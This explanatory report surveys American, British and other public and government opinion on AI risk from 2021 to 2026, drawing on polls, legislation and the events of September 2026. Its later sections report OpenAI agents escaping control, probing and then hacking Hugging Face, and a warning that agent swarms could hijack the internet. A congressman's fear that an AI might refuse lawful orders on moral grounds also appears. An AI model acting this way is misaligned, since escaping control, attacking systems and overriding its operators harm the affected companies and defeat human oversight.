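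Opinions of AI companies moved in the same way. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies about equally favourably in 2024, and that two years later Republicans liked them more and Democrats hardly at all. The newspaper links the change to the new administration's support for the industry. This is consistent with people taking cues from their party. But Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, so partisanship can explain only the later changes.

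Democrats and Republicans differ less on what to do about AI. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Opposition to new data centres near home had risen in both parties since the spring, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Republican opposition grew even though Republicans' expectations of AI itself barely changed over the same period.

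### Users are more hopeful, but not about everything

On some questions, frequent users of AI worry less than people who never use it, as we would expect if people get used to AI by using it. In the YouGov poll of June 2025, 32% of the sample used AI tools at least weekly. Of these weekly users, 51% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. Among all respondents, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one, so the figures for the remaining two-thirds must have been roughly 14% and 56%.

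In an April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

These results are compatible because the first question asks people to weigh AI's good effects against its bad ones, while the second asks whether one terrible outcome worries them. Someone who thinks AI is powerful can expect it to cure diseases and also fear that it will escape control. People who think AI is overrated may expect it to make society worse by filling the internet with low-quality content, without imagining that it could kill anybody.

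Age explains some of the gap in extinction concern too, since young people both used AI more and feared extinction more. To illustrate with invented proportions, suppose half of the frequent users but only a tenth of the never-users belonged to a young group in which 60% were concerned, and everyone else belonged to an older group in which 30% were. Then 45% of frequent users and 33% of never-users would be concerned even if using AI made no difference, so age alone would account for 12 of the 26 points.

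People who never used AI may also have had no settled opinion about it. In the same YouGov poll, frequent users were much less likely than other Americans to be unsure about pausing AI development. They were more likely to oppose a pause, but supported one at least as often. Both groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything.

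No later poll repeats that comparison exactly, but two make similar ones. In YouGov's December 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* In the February and March 2026 poll about technology in general, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else (43% and 41%). Neither result suggests that knowing more about AI or having worked in the industry makes people less afraid of catastrophe.

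The most detailed comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, which divided 1,319 of its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it "many times" or "almost every day", and light users less often. The table gives the percentage of each group who held each view.

| View | Never used | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
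| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Its impact on education will be negative | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Its impact on children's safety online will be negative | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Its impact on privacy will be negative | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 64 | 60 | 60 |

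The gaps between heavy users and people who never used AI on AI's overall impact and on education exceed the margin of error, which is about 10 points for a difference between the two groups. There is no gap on jobs or privacy. In the spring wave of the same survey, heavy users were also at least as worried about losing their own job or working hours as people who never used AI (31% and 26%), although many of the people who never used AI were not working.

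Heavy users seem to be more hopeful because they expect larger benefits, not because they dismiss possible harms to jobs or privacy. The biggest difference in the spring wave was on medical research, where 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected a positive impact, though part of that difference comes from non-users who were unsure. Most heavy users still want more regulation.

People may also judge AI's effects on society separately from their own experience with it. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. While 43% were more worried about society than about themselves, the reverse was true for 2.4%. For people who separate the two, a chatbot's help with homework or a spreadsheet is weak evidence about how AI will affect everyone else.

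### Does using AI change people's minds?

None of these comparisons can show that using AI makes people hopeful, because people choose whether to use it. Those who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it, and those who dislike it may stop. If 40 of 100 users are worried and ten of the worried ones stop using AI, the worried share of users falls from 40% to 33% (30 of 90) without anyone changing their mind.

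A survey that follows the same people can avoid this problem, and most of Annenberg's respondents took part in both the spring and summer 2026 waves. The correlation between their reported AI use in the two waves was only 0.66, so many of them had changed how often they used it. In the full samples, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Over the same four months, the share expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users.

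This pattern would appear if some users had grown pessimistic about AI and stopped using it, which would move them into the non-user group. However, the changes within each group are small enough to be due to chance, and Annenberg reports changes in individuals' answers only for the whole sample. A proper test would compare people who started using AI between two surveys with similar people who did not. A better test would give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users a reason to start.

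The growth in chatbot use allows a rough check on whether using AI reduces worry. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who have used a chatbot grew from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026. The first row of the table shows a 25-point gap in worry between heavy users and non-users. If becoming a user made a person 25 points less likely to worry, the new users, 16% of adults, would have lowered national worry by 4 points (0.16 × 25). But general concern stayed level. Either using AI reduces worry much less than the gap implies, or something else raised worry at the same time.

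Differences between age groups support the same conclusion. In the Annenberg survey, 37% of adults under 30 and 46% of those aged 30 to 49 were heavy users, compared with 21% of people aged 65 and over. Heavy users are more hopeful than non-users in the population as a whole, yet the two younger groups were more likely than the oldest to expect harm. If using AI does make people less worried, the effect is too weak to outweigh whatever is alarming younger adults.

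In the Clearer Thinking study, knowledge of AI seems to matter as little as politics did. People's ratings of their own knowledge did not predict how concerned they were, even when Travis M. looked for curved relationships as well as straight ones. Only ten of the 403 participants called themselves experts, so the study can't rule out that real expertise makes a difference. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all the personal characteristics together explained just 8% of the variation in concern.

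### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, March 2026) reported that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew had asked than in the United States. Across the countries in that survey, the typical share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, and 42% felt both equally, according to Tech Brew. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited in June 2025.

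That difference is hard to explain if releases alone determine how people feel. The main models became available in much of the world at about the same time, so people in many countries saw the same sequence of small steps. If small steps dulled worry, or large ones raised it, equally everywhere, countries should not differ so much. National news, politics, job markets and trust in government presumably shape how people interpret the releases. But the international survey measured each country only once, so it compares levels of concern, not changes. A country with little concern in 2025 may have been either more or less worried in 2022.

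Polls from before and after ChatGPT's release show that fear of extinction from AI had spread in Britain too by mid-2023. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry about its effects had increased further. The 2023 and 2026 polls both followed heavy news coverage, so they are better evidence that warnings reach the British public than that people stay as worried between warnings.

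In China, the Weibo posts that Tian, Tong and colleagues studied became more positive in 2023, around the time Americans' concern was rising. The posts cover only a few months, so they can't show whether that difference lasted.

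## Did lawmakers and governments take alarm after ChatGPT, and did it last?

Governments took alarm at AI in 2023 and acted within months. By early 2025 the White House had revoked its main AI safety order and the British government was delaying a promised AI law, although legislatures still spent far more time on AI than before ChatGPT. Concern had returned in Washington by June 2026, when officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model.

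### Surveys of policymakers

Pollsters rarely survey politicians about AI, and have hardly ever repeated their questions. The best before-and-after evidence comes from American local government. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 about the effects they expected from AI and the rules they favoured. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. If both samples were random, the margin of error for that change would be about 6 points. Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans did, but Republicans shifted towards majority support between the two surveys.

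The officials' expectations of what AI would do hardly changed. They had mixed feelings about it in both years, so they did not become alarmed, but they became much more willing to regulate it. Similarly, the British public's desire for precautions had grown more than its fear.

Like the national polls, the two surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the warnings. Without a third survey, we don't know whether the officials' support lasted. Local officials also have little power over companies like OpenAI.

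British members of Parliament (MPs) were fairly relaxed about AI in spring 2023. YouGov questioned 108 of them between 3 and 31 May for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), and 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about it. Only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 27% were more pessimistic than optimistic and that 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to oversee AI, a job the government had given them two months earlier. The margin of error is about 9 points. Almost all the interviews took place before the extinction statement of 30 May, so the survey shows MPs' mood just before the government's most alarmed period.

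### What moved officials in 2023

On 16 May 2023, senators from both parties questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI at a hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Altman told them, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*).

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had a duty to act on AI before the risks became real, according to Courthouse News. He seemed more interested in avoiding a repeat of that failure than in the risk of extinction. In the *Transcript* published by Hendrix (2023), he quotes Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggests that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

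President Joe Biden's staff gave similar reasons for the executive order he signed on 30 October 2023. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing how three seconds of someone's voice could produce a fake conversation. Reed added that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI as its villain and found "plenty more to worry about". An aide told these anecdotes to promote the order, but they fit the alarm claim well, because Biden was frightened mostly by software that anyone could use.

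Biden's order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, told the government's standards institute to write safety standards, and gave agencies 90 to 365 days to finish their tasks. The White House had earlier obtained voluntary commitments from the companies.

In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded more directly to the warnings about extinction. His government published a "pro-innovation" plan for AI on 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter. Within about two months, Sunak was reportedly worried enough about advanced AI to consider revising the plan, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving?*. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed existential threats, among other subjects. All three executives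 signed the extinction statement the following week. Sunak shared it online and told broadcasters that the government was "looking very carefully" at the risk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

Sunak quoted the statement in full that October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of such risks. The statement therefore gave him at least a public reason to act, even though American polls show no lasting rise in fear of extinction after it. It probably didn't start his interest in AI, since he had already raised the subject at a G7 summit and met three of the signatories.

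Sunak has since described on the podcast Tools and Weapons how he came to organize a summit. He said that governments had developed nuclear weapons but private companies had developed AI, so the companies had to take part. His work may bias his recollection. He now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, according to PoliticsHome, and Microsoft's president hosts the podcast.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration that acknowledged potentially catastrophic risks, according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*. Sunak announced that friendly governments could test eight companies' models before release. He had promised an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, and the United States announced its own during the summit.

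But Sunak voiced this alarm while refusing to legislate. In the October speech he told people not to lose sleep over extinction and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he told reporters at Bletchley that AI might pose risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, and said later that day that governments first needed to be able to test the models. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* notes that Britain had no plans for an AI law. The summit and the institute required little of the companies, and the testing was voluntary.

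### Attention after the peak

Legislatures stayed interested in AI after the headlines about extinction faded. The table combines counts from two yearly reports by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
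| AI bills proposed in Congress | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| AI laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US federal regulations that mention AI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| Legislative sessions that mentioned AI, 75 countries and territories | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and in 2025 it was still more than five times the 2022 figure. Most of the other counts kept growing after 2023. Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern for older issues.

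However, these counts include attention of any kind, so a politician who mentions AI may be praising it, and the federal regulations of 2025 include presidential orders that removed restrictions. Attention also does not guarantee action. Congress passed only four of the AI bills it considered in 2024, and many of the state laws dealt with narrow problems such as fake sexual images and chatbots that pose as therapists.

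### The cooling of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk that would have required developers to safety-test the most advanced models before release and allowed the state to sue over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that its standards were excessive, as Stanford HAI reports. He still sounded alarmed in his veto message, agreeing that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous.

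Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Other states also retreated from broad rules. Colorado postponed the main deadlines of its 2024 law on discrimination by AI, and Texas removed most duties for private companies from its bill before passing it, according to Stanford HAI. Lawmakers in these states were still concerned but were willing to do less about it, much as Downs expected of people once they learned what solving a problem would require.

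The federal government changed course more abruptly. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and within days ordered agencies to remove barriers to American dominance in AI. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President J. D. Vance told other leaders he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and suggested that governments should question whether safety rules requested by large established companies would mainly protect those companies. In June the administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

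Britain's behaviour is harder to interpret. Like the United States, it refused to sign the Paris declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, which 60 countries endorsed, but it did so partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after Vance's speech, the government renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or free speech, but would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This suggests that the government had lost interest in social harms more than in catastrophic ones.

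Britain's delay in regulating AI is better evidence that governments' alarm faded. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, then kept delaying the bill. But in February 2025, a poll reported by Perrigo (2025) in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* found that the British public wanted far stricter rules than its government did.

The European Union kept to its timetable for most of 2025. Its first bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August. But in November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses.

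### Why did governments cool?

A change of government best explains what happened in Washington. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so within hours of taking office, too soon for a gradual loss of fear to explain it. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Democratic congressman Seth Magaziner said Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Members of both parties had worked together in 2023 and 2024, and a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations.

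That cooperation had largely broken down by 2026. NOTUS journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members of Congress by their attitude to AI, based on their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive and fewer than 15% critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed critical and fewer than 15% positive. The sorting was subjective, and Mathur has no comparable count for 2023, but members of both parties confirmed the split. Republicans in the general public had also become less worried since 2023. Concern within a government can therefore fall without any official changing their mind, if voters replace worried officials with unworried ones.

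Newsom was governor before and after his veto, so an election can't explain it. In Britain, Labour had promised more regulation than Sunak, so its election victory should have brought stricter rules. Something else must have weakened the will to regulate in both California and Britain.

Competition with China is the reason Republicans most often give. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman, described AI to NOTUS as an economic issue, a security issue and "a China issue". But China was already a rival in 2023, when Sunak invited it to Bletchley, and the Biden administration pursued safety cooperation and competition with China at the same time. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, and a week later it tightened controls on the sale of chipmaking equipment to China. The rivalry can explain the cooling only if politicians came to see safety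 rules as an obstacle to winning. Some politicians who expect very powerful AI seem to reason that way. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on LessWrong, lists the Republican congressman Rick Crawford among those who take AGI seriously, but his concern is losing the race. A stronger model may alarm such a politician and still make him want faster development.

The argument that industry lobbying reduced lawmakers' alarm rests mostly on evidence that companies had opportunities to influence them. According to Stanford HAI, industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 27% in the Congress of 2023–24 to 37% in the next one, while the academic share fell from 25% to 15%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry was spending heavily on the 2026 elections and that this "obviously affects members of Congress". OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked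 the Senate for regulation in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. None of this shows that lobbying changed a particular decision, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a spending bill, although large AI companies had wanted relief from those rules.

Habituation has the least direct support of the explanations. If officials had simply got used to AI, their interest should have faded in both parties at about the same rate, but it neither faded in both nor changed at a similar rate. Officials are using AI more. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their views on issues, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). But Penta asked about use, and officials who use a chatbot may still want to restrict the company that makes it.

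A weaker normalization claim is more plausible, namely that two years of releases without a disaster made it politically safer to revoke a safety order or delay a bill. Vance's speech also fits a different explanation for falling alarm, a loss of trust in the people who gave the warnings. The signatures of company heads had impressed Sunak in 2023, but Vance was suspicious when large companies asked for regulation.

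The dip in Americans' fear of extinction may have made the change easier, but it can't explain why the White House kept deregulating as that fear rose again during 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The first eight months of 2026

Alarm was spreading again in Congress by the spring. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a news story republished by the Office of Rep. Min, describes a private gathering in April where members of both parties shared their fears. One Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about the use of AI in the war with Iran. A Republican feared that an AI might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. These worries concern AI that works well enough to be used everywhere, and most have little to do with extinction.

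Some politicians were reluctant to be counted among the critics. Mathur of NOTUS first classed Dave Min, a Democratic congressman, as critical because he had warned that AI's effects could mean "a revolution on our hands". When asked to confirm this, Min sent a milder statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". About a dozen Democrats similarly moved from "critical" to "mixed", which suggests that party strategy and fundraising shape what members are willing to say as well as what they do.

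Politicians also reacted to what new models could do. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) describes Congress as startled by a development thought too dangerous for the public. The description fits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who took part in the May 2023 hearing, told the outlet that there "needs to be legislation on this". Three years after that hearing, he and Blumenthal, two of its leading senators, were still asking for a law. They had proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI.

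The executive branch went further than Congress. In its June request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, the administration sought more control over a release than Biden's order had given the government. That order mainly required companies to report test results. NOTUS also reports that Trump signed an order in 2026 adding some oversight of AI companies, though he still generally opposed strict regulation. Neither a change of president nor an end to the contest with China can explain the reversal, because neither had happened since 2025. The most likely cause is that the danger had become concrete, with models that could break into computer systems.

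Security incidents during the summer, including one that led OpenAI to pause a training run in August, added to the pressure. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by early September, before the company heads called for slower development, lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals because they feared developers were losing control of their models.

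Belief in the most extreme dangers was still uncommon in Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that only about 20 of the 535 voting members seemed convinced that AGI was coming, including Blumenthal and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. The post used one AI model to search for each member's statements and another to score them, so the number is rough, and members may believe more than they say in public. Unlike views on regulation, belief in AGI did not follow party lines. Congressional aides were also cautious. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* reported in February 2026 that 57% of those surveyed wanted a mixture of federal and state rules instead of a single national standard.

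British lawmakers were more willing to talk about extinction, partly because campaigners had sought them out. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians. More than 100 lawmakers backed its call for the promised bill on advanced AI, according to MLex's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*. That is about 7% of the two houses. MPs debated AI safety in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but in a chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

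## What set off the alarm of September 2026, and whom did it reach?

Warnings from people who build AI set off the alarm of September 2026, soon after AI agents belonging to OpenAI had hacked another company. Within a week of the first warning, 63% of Americans told pollsters there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). It is much less certain whether people had become more worried, because few of that month's poll questions had been asked before, and answers to one of those few barely changed. Governments announced pledges and proposals over the next three months, none of which obliges a company to slow down.

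### A resignation and an essay

Some of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Express Tribune reported that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack, so there had been an earlier chance to notice the problem. In early September, OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, despite its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

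On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and claiming that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

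Coxon's senior colleague Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). This made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent.

Two days after the resignation, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. Such figures usually count how often a post appeared on a screen worldwide, so far fewer people may have read the posts. Most Americans probably heard about them from the news, if at all.

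On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face incident could have been far worse. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The warning was specific and fairly near-term, whereas the extinction statement of 2023 gave no mechanism or date.

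Amodei asked for less than the six-month halt proposed in the pause letter. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and added that "progress will still seem fast". The concrete measures Berkowitz describes concern oversight more than speed. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so they could check its safety procedures and report incidents, and Amodei called on other companies to do the same. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

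Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, then asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and other adversaries. She also asked for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let officials block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman, Musk and Amodei all favoured going more slowly by September 2026. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, and the other two had signed the extinction statement.

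In September 2026, the CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down, agreeing with some of their critics. Others had said so earlier that year. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that researchers thought the leading companies were too focused on racing each other while safety fell behind, and that demonstrators had marched through San Francisco on 11 July to "Stop the AI Race".

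### Were the warnings sincere?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei's essay argued for stopping open source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". A later Associated Press investigation reached a similar but milder judgement about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety rules in an unregulated market, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). By then Altman had raised the subject at the United Nations Security Council.

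The rules Anthropic requested would benefit the company. Limits on chip sales would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a rich company can comply with a testing law more easily than a small one. Musk had an interest too, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. But someone who sincerely feared a takeover of the internet might ask for the same rules, so the benefit to Anthropic does not settle what Amodei believes.

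Coxon's case is clearer because his warning cost him money. He gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. In the same interview he blamed competition more than bad intentions: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Competition also explains how company heads could want a slowdown without starting one. Each would lose ground by slowing down alone, and Berkowitz notes that Anthropic had gone back and forth on whether doing so was worthwhile.

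The companies' later conduct fits either view of their motives. The Express Tribune reported in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create a standards body, which could make the industry safer or let it write its own rules. OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

About half of Americans thought the AI leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. A person can believe that an executive is frightened of a product and still not trust that executive to handle it safely.

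### What Americans said in September

The 63% comes from an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. Asked to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", while 22% thought it very small or non-existent, according to Landymore. His headline, that most Americans are now "terrified", overstates these results. Only 37% put the risk above moderate, and the poll did not measure fear. Some who chose "almost certain" may also have meant only that AI could destroy humanity, not that it would.

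In a Quinnipiac University poll taken after two weeks or more of warnings, an even larger share of adults, 73%, were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The words "could potentially" make it easy for respondents to say they are concerned.

Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. The September warnings were largely about agents that nobody controls, so most people either had not taken in that part of the message or still found human misuse more threatening. But people had to choose one, and many of the 52% may have feared both.

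CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Pessimism about AI outweighed optimism, although Americans were hopeful about scientific advances. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for a halt depended on which alternatives a poll offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the possible benefits. Quinnipiac University offered four options, including a slowdown. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Although 77% therefore wanted development to stop or slow, many people who would choose a pause over continuing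 might be satisfied with a slowdown.

Support for rules was broader still. In the same Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Almost three-quarters thought it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

The largest probability sample of the month came from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view. The margin of error is 2.9 points, larger than the 2.2 points for Public First's Politico poll, even though AP-NORC interviewed more people. Public First calculated its margin as if for a simple random sample, without allowing for weighting. AP-NORC's margin presumably does allow for weighting,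 so it reflects the uncertainty more realistically.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about half gave that priority to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China. People had thus come to see losing control of AI as just as pressing a concern for the government as jobs, at least at the end of a month of news about rogue agents.

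### Did opinion move?

Americans were already worried before September, so only questions that pollsters had asked earlier can show whether the warnings caused alarm.

Quinnipiac University asked one such question in late March and again in September. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives went from 55% to 53%, the share who expected more good stayed at 34%, and the share with no opinion went from 11% to 13%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the change would be 4.4 points, so the true change would probably lie between a fall of about 6 points and a rise of about 2. On this evidence, the events of September did not much increase the share of Americans who expect AI to make their own lives worse.

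That question may be a poor measure of the effect of these warnings, though. Coxon and Amodei warned of loss of control and catastrophe. People who newly feared rogue agents could still find AI useful at work, and a question about daily life would not measure their alarm.

Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival doesn't show whether concern had risen, because there is no earlier Quinnipiac figure to compare it with. It is 18 points higher than Monmouth University's 55% from January 2023 and 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% from April 2026, but these differences don't measure change because the polls asked different questions.

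Comparing support for a pause would produce the opposite error. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause, well below the 69% in YouGov's first poll of April 2023, but YouGov did not ask people to weigh a pause against the benefits of carrying on.

Fox News, YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development in January, May and September 2026 respectively, with similar answer options. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the Fox News poll. The figures are percentages.

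| Interviews | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Democrats: too fast | Republicans: too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 59 | 33 | 6 | – | – |
| 9–11 May 2026 | 71 | 27 | 2 | 77 | 68 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | 64 | 27 | 8 | 76 | 54 |

The table shows that a majority already thought AI was moving too fast months before the September warnings, though it does not show a trend, because each row comes from a different pollster. The September figure is lower than the one from early May and about the same as the 65% that YouGov found three weeks later. If the warnings had greatly increased the number of people who wanted AI to slow down, the September figure would probably have been higher.

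The main evidence of a rise comes from the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, which asked how serious the risks of AI are. About 42% of Americans called them very serious, assuming equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans. YouGov described concern as "rising quickly", though many people still expected large benefits. YouGov has surveyed opinion on AI repeatedly since 2023, so its description deserves some weight.

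Both findings could be right. People who already expected harm may have come to see the danger as more serious, which would raise the share giving the strongest answer without changing how many expected more harm than good. This would still count as alarm. But the evidence for September is thin, and the rise may have begun earlier in the summer, with the security incidents and the release of Astra.

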